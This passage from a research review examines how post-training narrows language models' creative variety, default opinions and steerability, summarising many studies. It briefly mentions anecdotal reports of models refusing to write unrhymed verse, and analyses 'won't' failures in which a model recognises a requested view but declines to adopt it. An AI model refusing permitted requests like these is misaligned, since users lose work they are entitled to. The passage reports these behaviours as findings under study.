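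The reply is more convincing for the default Assistant than for the tour guide. If fine-tuning changed only which character the model plays by default, an explicit instruction to play someone else should override it. Costa and Vicente also asked the original models to play toxic characters, and in those roles the models gave little weight to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code instead rated those values highly, along with nearly everything else. Some untested character might answer that way, but the results do not fit the switch to a villain that the selection view suggests.

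The evidence for collapse has weaknesses too. It comes from one model and one training run of each kind. The internal change was also small outside the last layers, and the two kinds of training differed by about half a percentage point when averaged over the whole network.

Robustness also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so harmful content did not cause most of the instability. This counts against the claim that misalignment involves a special kind of collapse, but it may matter more for ordinary fine-tuning, because harmless training on a narrow task was enough to make the same character answer the same question less consistently. Standard post-training uses much broader data and may do less damage. However, the starting models had already been through it, so the experiment can't show how much consistency they had lost by then, or whether they had also become harder to steer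 towards particular viewpoints.

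## Style and creative range: lost variety or fewer poor answers

A base model's creative writing is varied partly because much of it is bad. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories from different training stages of Olmo 3 but leaves out the base model because its stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit. If post-training mainly removes text like that, little of value is lost when diversity falls. But post-training may also remove good answers, such as unusual plots or free verse. Researchers have to measure quality as well as variety to tell which is happening, and many studies measure only variety.

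### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguished two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ, and across-input diversity is how much its responses to different prompts differ. A model that tells the same joke every time it is asked for one about coffee has low per-input diversity on that prompt. If it answers every request in the same voice, its across-input diversity may be low too.

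Researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a single post varied much less than the SFT model's, both in wording and in embedding distance. Across posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied. A test of whether summaries contradicted one another found no meaningful difference between the models, either for a single post or across posts.

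Summaries of the same post should mean much the same thing, so some of this loss may be an improvement. GPT-4, as judge, also rated the RLHF summaries higher. The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it leaves out any variety already lost by that stage. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

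One result is hard to reconcile with the objective-based view. Raising β reduced per-input diversity, although it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Training had probably not reached the optimum.

### Tasks on which every answer is equally good

If a user asks for a random number between 0 and 10, no number is better than another, so strongly favouring one does not make a model more accurate. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave this task to the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers, or more. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified an existing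 preference.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly, but their sequences most often contained no repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three, as the base models' sequences did.

The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A model's loss rate is therefore roughly the probability it gives its most likely hiding place. At 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 25% of rounds. The Tulu versions lost 47% after SFT, 65% after DPO and 67% after the full recipe. A perfectly random player would lose about 14%.

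The answers lost in these cases were valid, but few people need a language model to pick random numbers, so poetry is a more realistic test. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models' poems were more pleasant. If labellers usually choose the more pleasant of two poems, preference training will make original poems rarer even when they are good.

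### How much models repeat themselves and one another

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per model to 100 of them. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses to the same query exceeded 0.8.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible reasons but did not test these explanations.

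For comparison, they report that randomly paired responses have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They instead measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

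Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a language model label the comparisons in responses from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90% of the responses and weaving in 3%, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. The two-cluster description was therefore inaccurate, but the models look hardly more varied under the corrected one.

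They add that people might also choose rivers, since the comparison is ancient, and that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompt. This is a fair objection to calling the models less creative than people, but it doesn't explain why they differ from base models, which completed metaphors about time in many ways when Fortier and colleagues gave them a plain opening.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that the reward models used in training tracked human ratings less closely among responses of similar quality. At a small β, such mismatches can make a model lose good answers. However, correlations usually fall when researchers restrict the range of quality, so part of the drop would occur with any imperfect judge.

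### Stories by models and by people

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared stories by models and people. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with human stories of 200 to 300 words. To reduce copying, they used pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models then wrote stories from the same prompts.

Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative; they did not score creativity. When the reference was by one model and the options were a story by another model and one by a human, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. Two annotators agreed on 86 of the 100 comparisons, which is high for a literary judgement.

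The researchers then automated the comparisons. In a test with four leading models, a human story was closer than a model's story to another human story only 7% of the time. This can happen even if human stories are distinctive, because a story near the middle of a scattered group is closer to most of its members than they are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models write a kind of average human story.

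Each model is in some ways like a single author, so it is unfair to expect it to match the variety of many people. The similarity between different companies' models is therefore stronger evidence of lost variety than each model's repetition of itself. The human sample was also somewhat selective. It included only stories with at least 100 upvotes, so it was probably less varied than amateur fiction in general.

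The SFT version of Olmo 3 repeated itself less than the DPO and RL versions did. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the SFT model's stories noticeably less alike but had little effect on the other two models' stories. Preference training therefore seems to narrow the range of plots further than SFT does, but the study didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

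### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure diversity only among outputs of adequate quality. On this measure, post-training and larger model size can increase diversity, because a tuned model produces more usable answers. This finding is the main evidence for the view that much of the lost variety came from poor answers.

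Which model produces more usable plots can depend on how many stories are sampled. Suppose that 30% of a base model's stories are readable and each readable one has a different plot, while a tuned model's stories are all readable but use only four plots. In ten attempts, the base model gives about three different plots in readable stories and the tuned model almost four. In 100 attempts, the base model gives about 30 and the tuned model still gives four. The tuned model is therefore better for a user who wants a few ideas, but someone willing to sort through a hundred drafts would get more from the base model.

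Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *NoveltyBench* around this trade-off. They sampled ten responses from each of 20 tuned models to prompts such as "Tell me a riddle", and used a classifier to count how many were different enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7. Eight of the researchers also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though all eight came from one university.

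The benchmark also has a utility score that combines variety with quality. Each new answer earns a quality rating from 1 to 10, and a repeat earns nothing. Later answers count for less, because the score assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × (rating of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

With p at 0.8 and ten answers, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.2, and a model that gives ten different answers, each rated 3, scores 3.0. With p at 0, only the first answer counts, so the scores become 10 and 3. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption about how patient users are.

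Accounting for quality changed the results. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but had a lower utility score (2.8 against 3.3), which means many of its extra answers were poor. But Gemma 2 2B, another small model, had the highest utility score of all, 4.6, so its variety was useful by this measure. Larger models in the same family scored lower.

### Agreement in meaning, differences in form

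Even when quality is held constant, researchers have to decide which differences count. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. The models were very similar by embedding distance but differed much more in wording, use of headers, and how they opened and closed responses.

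In a test with 90 pairs of responses, embedding similarity correlated only moderately with people's judgements of how similar the responses were in meaning (0.42), and not significantly with their judgements of similarity in form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence gave scores that correlated better with the judgements of meaning (0.61). People's judgements of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning, but also on form.

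The same measure can make different models look alike or distinct, depending on the baseline. The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two responses from one model, 0.18 between responses from different models and 0.90 between random pairs. On a scale where 1 means that different models are as alike as repeated samples from one model and 0 means that they are as unlike as random pairs, the similarity is 0.91. Yet the distance between models is also about 74% larger than the distance within one. Most random pairs answer different prompts, so they are the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the scale only to rank measures.

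In a comparison of models released between 2024 and 2026, variety within a model changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those, newer models repeated themselves more. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21 measures. Over the same period, the embedding distance between models fell by 10% while the sentence-level distance rose by 10%, so whether models appear to be converging or diverging depends on which distance is used.

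These trends mix many changes in model design, so we can learn more about post-training by comparing training stages. Preference training made Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 more similar in content and wording, and the embedding distance between them fell from 0.25 after SFT to 0.17 after DPO. But their openings, closings and use of headers, which had become distinctive during SFT, grew further apart in the later stages.

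### Recovering good answers

If the lost variety consisted mostly of errors, restoring it should make a model worse. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) tested this with a method called REDIPO. For each prompt, the method sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its tuned version. The tuned model then rewrote the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their topic, so that clumsy prose would not rule out a good idea.

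The researchers filtered out unsafe and poor answers, then paired the remaining ones that had similar reward scores. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one less similar to its closest match among the other answers to the prompt. They then trained the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench's curated prompts.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, after REDIPO |
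|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

REDIPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. When asked to invent a monster for a game, the original Qwen model described a translucent child spirit in all ten attempts. After REDIPO, it described ten different monsters, including a spider with a stone body.

The loss in quality was small. Scores on a set of difficult real-world requests stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the original, and all three models complied with fewer harmful requests. However, Llama's accuracy in following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%.

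This is good evidence that post-training had suppressed acceptable answers as well as mistakes. The evidence that the base model's answers were essential is weaker, because the main ablations all kept them in the pool. When the researchers paired answers at random, Olmo gave only 5.8 distinct answers, so most of the gain depended on preferring the more unusual answer. All three models were small, and Samuel and colleagues measured diversity only with NoveltyBench.

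*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a change to SFT meant to preserve the base model's range of meanings. For stories from a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the change closed about 85% of the diversity gap that ordinary SFT leaves.

Higher diversity scores may not reflect what readers notice in a story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two features of creative writing, the emotional arc and the type of opening. The range of both narrowed, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A model could therefore write ten stories about different monsters and give them all the same emotional arc. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies implicit preferences in the reward, much as it does with typicality bias.

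Prompting for variety has similar limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The responses spread out in embedding space, and the best rewordings lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled one another more than they resembled human ones.

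### Which styles go and which stay

The table lists the kinds of style that post-training tends to remove or preserve by default, along with some that it adds.

| Kind of style | Usual result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less common ideas and examples | Become rare | When asked for a combat sport, Llama gave the same sentence about boxing ten times after ordinary DPO (Samuel and colleagues) |
| Unusual plots | Become rare | Models' stories resemble one another more than human stories do (Thennal D K and Hatzel) |
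| Varied emotional arcs and openings | Become rare | Both narrow even under diversity-preserving training (*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*) |
| Unrhymed verse | Probably becomes rare | Anecdotes, including reports of models refusing to write it (*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern.net) |
| Varied wording | Often stays | Olmo 3's wording stayed varied while its meanings converged (Karouzos and colleagues) |
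| Distinct events and claims within stories | Mostly stay | Olmo 3's stories still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed (Karouzos and colleagues) |
| Headers and stock openings and closings | Appear or become distinctive during SFT | Each model develops its own habits (Qiu and colleagues) |

The evidence on plots and less common ideas is the most consistent, since it comes from different models and from both human and automated judgements. The evidence on unrhymed verse is much weaker, because the reports don't show how often models refuse to write it or whether a better prompt would help.

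## Viewpoints: whether a suppressed view can still be called up

A narrow range of default views matters much less if users can get other views by asking, such as the case for deferring to one's boss. Most research on viewpoints has measured only defaults, so much less is known about which views a tuned model can adopt when told to.

### Default opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 when two sets of answers match exactly and falls as the answers get further apart on the answer scale.

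The base models best matched moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, while AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models. OpenAI's RLHF model, text-davinci-003, matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the base model davinci did, but the drop was larger for conservatives. The score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.773 to 0.683 for conservatives.

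text-davinci-003 matched even liberals less well than davinci did, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while the members of any real group disagree. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues consider almost a caricature of liberal opinion. The comparison has the same flaw as the 2022 reports on mode collapse, because text-davinci-003 was not derived from davinci.

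*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing open models with their actual base models. It used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, and after tuning they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. They were also closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, by 0.3 points before tuning and 4.5 points after. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to agreement with the United States.

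The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word. The base version of Mistral guessed the word about 8% of the time, whether the speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian. SFT raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Mistral did not get worse on any dialect, so the harm in its case was unequal improvement.

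Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind Starling, an open chat model, to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 poll of Americans, but Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers conclude that a reward model doesn't shape opinions on subjects that the training prompts never raise.

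Average opinions can also hide whether a model simulates different people or one uncertain person. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used an experiment in which people twice named the colour they associated with a word. A person's two answers usually differ less than the answers of two different people. They scored this gap for simulated populations, and no model reached the human score of 15.8.

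The researchers compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair given preference training. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is statistically significant but small compared with the human figure. In the Gemma pair, the preference-trained model scored higher than its counterpart when the researchers raised the temperature. Descriptions of a person's race, job and home town increased the spread of answers less than unrelated or scrambled text did, an early sign that demographic prompts are a weak way to restore variety.

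These studies used models that are now old, but a much larger recent study supports the same conclusion. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They measured the probability a model gave to each response, given everything the participant had seen and done up to that point.

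In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the difference grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

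Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models' most likely answer matched the human response less often than the base models' did. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, so post-training must also have changed which answers the models favoured. The largest differences were in experiments on language and reasoning. People make systematic errors in reasoning, so a model that has learned to avoid those errors will predict people less well. Post-training therefore removed some behaviour that most users would not want in an assistant.

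### Asking released models for another view

Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer their models towards each of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They used three kinds of prompt, such as telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat, and kept the best result for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they matched worst by default remained the worst matched.

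Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, to the prompt. This changed the accuracy of predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The result also held for base models, so post-training can't be the reason for the small effect. It held even in studies of development, where age does affect behaviour. However, even a person can predict little about what someone will do next in an experiment from their age and nationality, so this is a hard test of steerability.

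Examples of a person's earlier answers give a model more information. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks in which the right response depends on whose answers or which source the model must imitate. The researchers put a description and several examples in the prompt and asked models to predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons of accuracy, the instruction-tuned model was significantly worse than its base model in 35 and better in only 7. The tuned models had an advantage, because the researchers tried three prompt formats for each and reported the best.

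The same models could still learn from examples when a task had one correct answer. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues therefore distinguish between using examples to draw out a model's knowledge and using them to override its default predictions, and find that tuning impairs only the second. They suggest that instruction tuning makes these defaults too strong for a few examples to override, but leave the explanation to later work.

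One proposed remedy is a form of SFT on many sets of examples, each from one person or source. Models trained this way usually matched their base models at adapting to examples and sometimes did better. This fits the evidence that SFT narrows a model only when the example responses are narrow.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. It tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model, scored highest at 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3.

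The researchers read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write out percentages for each answer. The tuned models' written percentages were much more accurate than their token probabilities. A tuned model can therefore estimate fairly well how opinion divides even when its own answers are nearly unanimous. Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling prompts rely on the same ability.

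Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. They attribute this to tuned models interpreting the request more accurately but concentrating their probability on fewer answers. Estimating that 40% of people hold a view is also easier than reasoning from that view. These comparisons involve finished models that differ from their base versions in many ways, so they can't show what made a particular view harder to call up.

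### Training a model towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses a controlled experiment to test whether a suppressed view can still be called up. The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses other views unprompted, from steerability loss, in which the model also stops adopting those views when told to.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite ends of one of six cultural values from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

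- accepting hierarchy or preferring equal standing
- individual choice or loyalty to the group
- predictability or flexibility
- competitive achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or nearer-term benefits
- enjoyment or restraint

One question, for instance, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each value, for 12 runs per model and setting. For testing, they held out all questions about work and family and a third of those on other topics.

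They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At each checkpoint they ran three tests:

- In the default test, the model chose between the two actions with no guidance.
- In the steering test, the prompt described one end of the value as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception, even against its own preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both ends when told to.
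- In the recognition test, the prompt gave the same description and asked which action matched it, making clear that the model's own preference was irrelevant. Again, the model had to be right for both ends.

The researchers presented the actions in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a tendency to choose "A" could not affect the result. The table shows the averages for Llama on the test questions. The last row comes from a repair described below.

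| Llama 3.1 | Chooses the trained side by default | Steerable to both sides | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The 50% is automatic, because each value has one run in each direction.)

Steerability had fallen to 27% after only 48 updates, each on a single question. The loss also spread to topics absent from training. On questions about work and family, the model favoured the trained side 99% of the time by default, and steerability was 1%. For five of the six values, the original model clearly favoured one side, and steerability fell faster when training pushed against that preference.

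This spread seems to conflict with Ryan and colleagues' finding that a reward model's opinions about countries did not carry over to the tuned model. The likely explanation is that CDEval's training questions directly involve the value being tested, even when the topic changes, while Starling's training may hardly have covered the merits of different countries.

### How much the penalty protects

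Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty's strength. In the usual notation, where β is the strength itself, their RLHF runs ranged from 0.2 to 0.001 (their 1,000). Llama chose the trained side by default 52% of the time at a β of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. Steerability and recognition fell during training at every β, and fell faster at lower values.

The researchers also trained reward models on split preferences. At a β of 0.001, the fine-tuned model produced the trained default 93% of the time when preferences were split 75 to 25, as often as when they were unanimous, and 70% of the time when they were split 55 to 45. Fine-tuning thus amplified the majority preference, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

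The DPO runs separate the two kinds of loss most clearly. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely to one side at every β, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. A model can therefore take one side nearly every time by default and still adopt the other on request, if the penalty set by β is strong enough.

The multiple-choice results for RLHF need some caution because training used whole sentences as answers, while the tests compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. At a β of 0.1, the RLHF models put only 13% of their probability on either letter, so the test compared two unlikely outputs. The SFT result is more reliable, since steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters.

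### Answers in the model's own words

The loss was much milder when the model was asked to write a few sentences instead of choosing between two options. An AI judge rated the position of each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. Before training, Llama averaged 6.3 toward the view it was instructed to argue. After SFT, it averaged 5.1 when told to argue against the trained side. It still tended to argue for the requested view, but less firmly, even though it almost never chose that view from a pair of options.

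The default carried over to free-form answers, which the tuned model had never trained on. Without instructions, its answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1, towards the trained side. GPT-4.1 mini showed a similar pattern in a smaller check. It kept arguing for the opposing side through most of SFT and declined only at the last two checkpoints.

In free-form answers, a weaker penalty did not make the RLHF models harder to steer. Steerability fell during training at both settings, but it ended at 5.4 with the weaker penalty (β = 0.001) and 4.3 with the stronger one (β = 0.1). About a third of the answers were malformed at each setting, so this difference may not mean much. Either way, the evidence that weaker penalties reduce steerability more comes from the multiple-choice tests.

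### Whether the model can't or won't

Steering can fail because the model cannot identify which response fits the requested view, or because it can but selects the other one anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and use the recognition test to separate them. They count a "won't" failure when a model recognises both sides of a question but does not follow both, and a "can't" failure when it does neither.

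Most failures came from inability rather than refusal. Steerability and recognition fell at similar rates, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. On a smaller group of questions, recognition succeeded but steering failed, as one would expect if the model sometimes refuses to defer.

To test the connection, the researchers trained the final Llama checkpoints only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90% on the test questions, including those on work and family. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. Among the 87% of free-form answers that were valid, steerability rose to 6.6, slightly above its level before any one-sided training.

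The default survived the repair in ten of the twelve runs, with the model still choosing the side it was trained towards at least 92% of the time. That rate fell to 74% in the run trained towards competitive achievement and to 35% in the run trained towards nearer-term benefits.

The model probably still had the knowledge that the "can't" label implies it had lost. A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition test on about a quarter of the questions, because it has to be right twice. A model that always picked the same action, whatever the prompt described, would never pass. Llama passed on 11%, which is closer to always picking the same action than to guessing. One-sided training had shown it hundreds of questions with two possible responses and rewarded the same kind of response each time, so it may have learned to ignore the rest of the prompt. The recognition test uses a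 very similar prompt and would trigger the same habit.

Llama's free-form answers support this reading, since a model that couldn't tell the two sides apart could not argue for the less familiar one. The scores before training also support it, because they show that the recognition test misses some distinctions a model can make. Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both sides on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both views but failed the test.

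Recognition training may have worked by breaking the model's habit of answering without using the description in the prompt. Its examples have the same format, but the right answer depends on that description, so the model has to use it again. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and that the recovery does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. Training on an unrelated two-option task whose answer also depends on an instruction would help separate these explanations.

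A smaller replication further weakens the case for a causal link. The researchers took 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree, and trained models towards one group. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again improved both, raising steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, even though only steerability had fallen.

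Whichever explanation is right, a few updates on everyday dilemmas restored the opposing view, even on topics outside the repair data. So little training is unlikely to have taught Llama what group loyalty or restraint means. More probably, the model had kept the knowledge and stopped using it, which is roughly what the selection view predicts and fits the results of the advice study. A failed steering test therefore shows that instructions no longer elicit a view, but not that the network has lost it. The result also means that developers can give a model a firm default without making it less steerable.

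### How far the result applies to ordinary post-training

Dierking and colleagues did not try to imitate the training of a commercial assistant. Every SFT example favoured the same side, and most runs made three passes through the questions with no other data. Commercial post-training combines many aims, and many of its examples reward a model for following unusual instructions. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began and was still highly steerable on these questions, so ordinary training had evidently not removed its ability to take either side of an everyday dilemma.

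Results on political questions suggest that this ability does not extend to every subject. On these questions, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time and was steerable on fewer than half before the experiment changed it. This low initial steerability could come from earlier post-training, pretraining or the difficulty of inferring a group's opinion from its name. The released models that Sorensen and colleagues tested also adapted less well than their base versions, but those tests used examples instead of instructions.

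Multiple-choice training may exaggerate the loss as well, because a two-option format makes it easy to learn a fixed choice. The milder results for free-form answers are probably a better guide to what users of a chat assistant would notice. Each setting was also trained only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Setting how often each view appears

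Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default narrow. For questions on which several views should appear unprompted, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's responses that express each view, q is the mix the developer wants, and κ is the strength of the new penalty. (The paper's formula uses the inverses of the penalty strengths, which is equivalent.) Since q is separate from the reward, a developer can set it to an equal split on a question even if raters favour one side.

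They prove that the best model under this objective is a simple correction of the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. If response y expresses view s, then

π*(y) = π_RLHF(y) × p*(s) / p_RLHF(s)

The correction factor is the same for every response that expresses the same view, so the penalty changes how often each view appears but not the mix of responses within it. This is because the divergence between two models splits into one part for the shares of the views and another for the responses within each view. The new penalty depends only on the shares, so changing the mix within a view gains nothing.

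A second theorem gives the shares themselves:

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = κ / (κ + β)

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would recommend a detailed travel plan 98% of the time and an open itinerary 2% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. If κ equals β, w is one half and the shares become 88% and 12%. If κ is nine times β, they become 60% and 40%. If three quarters of the original arguments for an open itinerary were about spontaneity, that proportion does not change.

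With κ fixed, a view whose responses all earn less reward no longer disappears as β approaches zero. Its share depends on the target and on the reward gap between each view's best responses. For an even target and a gap of 0.5, the less rewarded view keeps a 38% share when κ is 1, but less than 1% when κ is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if κ is large compared with the reward gap.

Because the new objective leaves the responses within each view alone, it still concentrates on the highest-scoring ones in each view when β is low. A minority view could then survive as one stock argument that the model repeats whenever the view comes up.

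The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and another to place each response on a seven-point scale. It pools the responses to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by giving one-sided answers to every question, as long as the answers to different questions leaned in different directions. The theorems cover the version that treats each prompt separately, so their guarantees don't apply here.

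Dierking and colleagues tested this in two runs, each starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In each run, they rewarded one side of one value and set a target for another. In the first, the model's default preference for competitive achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while its answers about hierarchy moved closer to their target, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the default preference for enjoyment rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence for individual choice against group loyalty fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of that drop came from fewer neutral answers, and the two aims partly conflicted because many questions involved both values.

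These runs show that a developer can push one value hard while widening the range of views on another, at least as measured by the AI judge that also guided the training. They do not show whether the method keeps a model steerable. Dierking and colleagues leave that to future work, along with how to choose the target and whether to combine the method with recognition training.

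## Solution strategies: whether reinforcement learning removes ways of solving a problem

A maths problem can sometimes be solved with algebra, a geometric construction or a program that tries every case. If reinforcement learning leaves a model with only one of these strategies, the model may get more answers right on average but fail on problems that need another. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would not have this effect if it reached its optimum, which keeps all correct answers in their original proportions, but real training often misses that optimum. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR in practice removes strategies, only changes how often a model uses them, or adds new ones.

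Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, perhaps because B needs a strategy that rarely worked on the training problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
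|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 78% | 50% |
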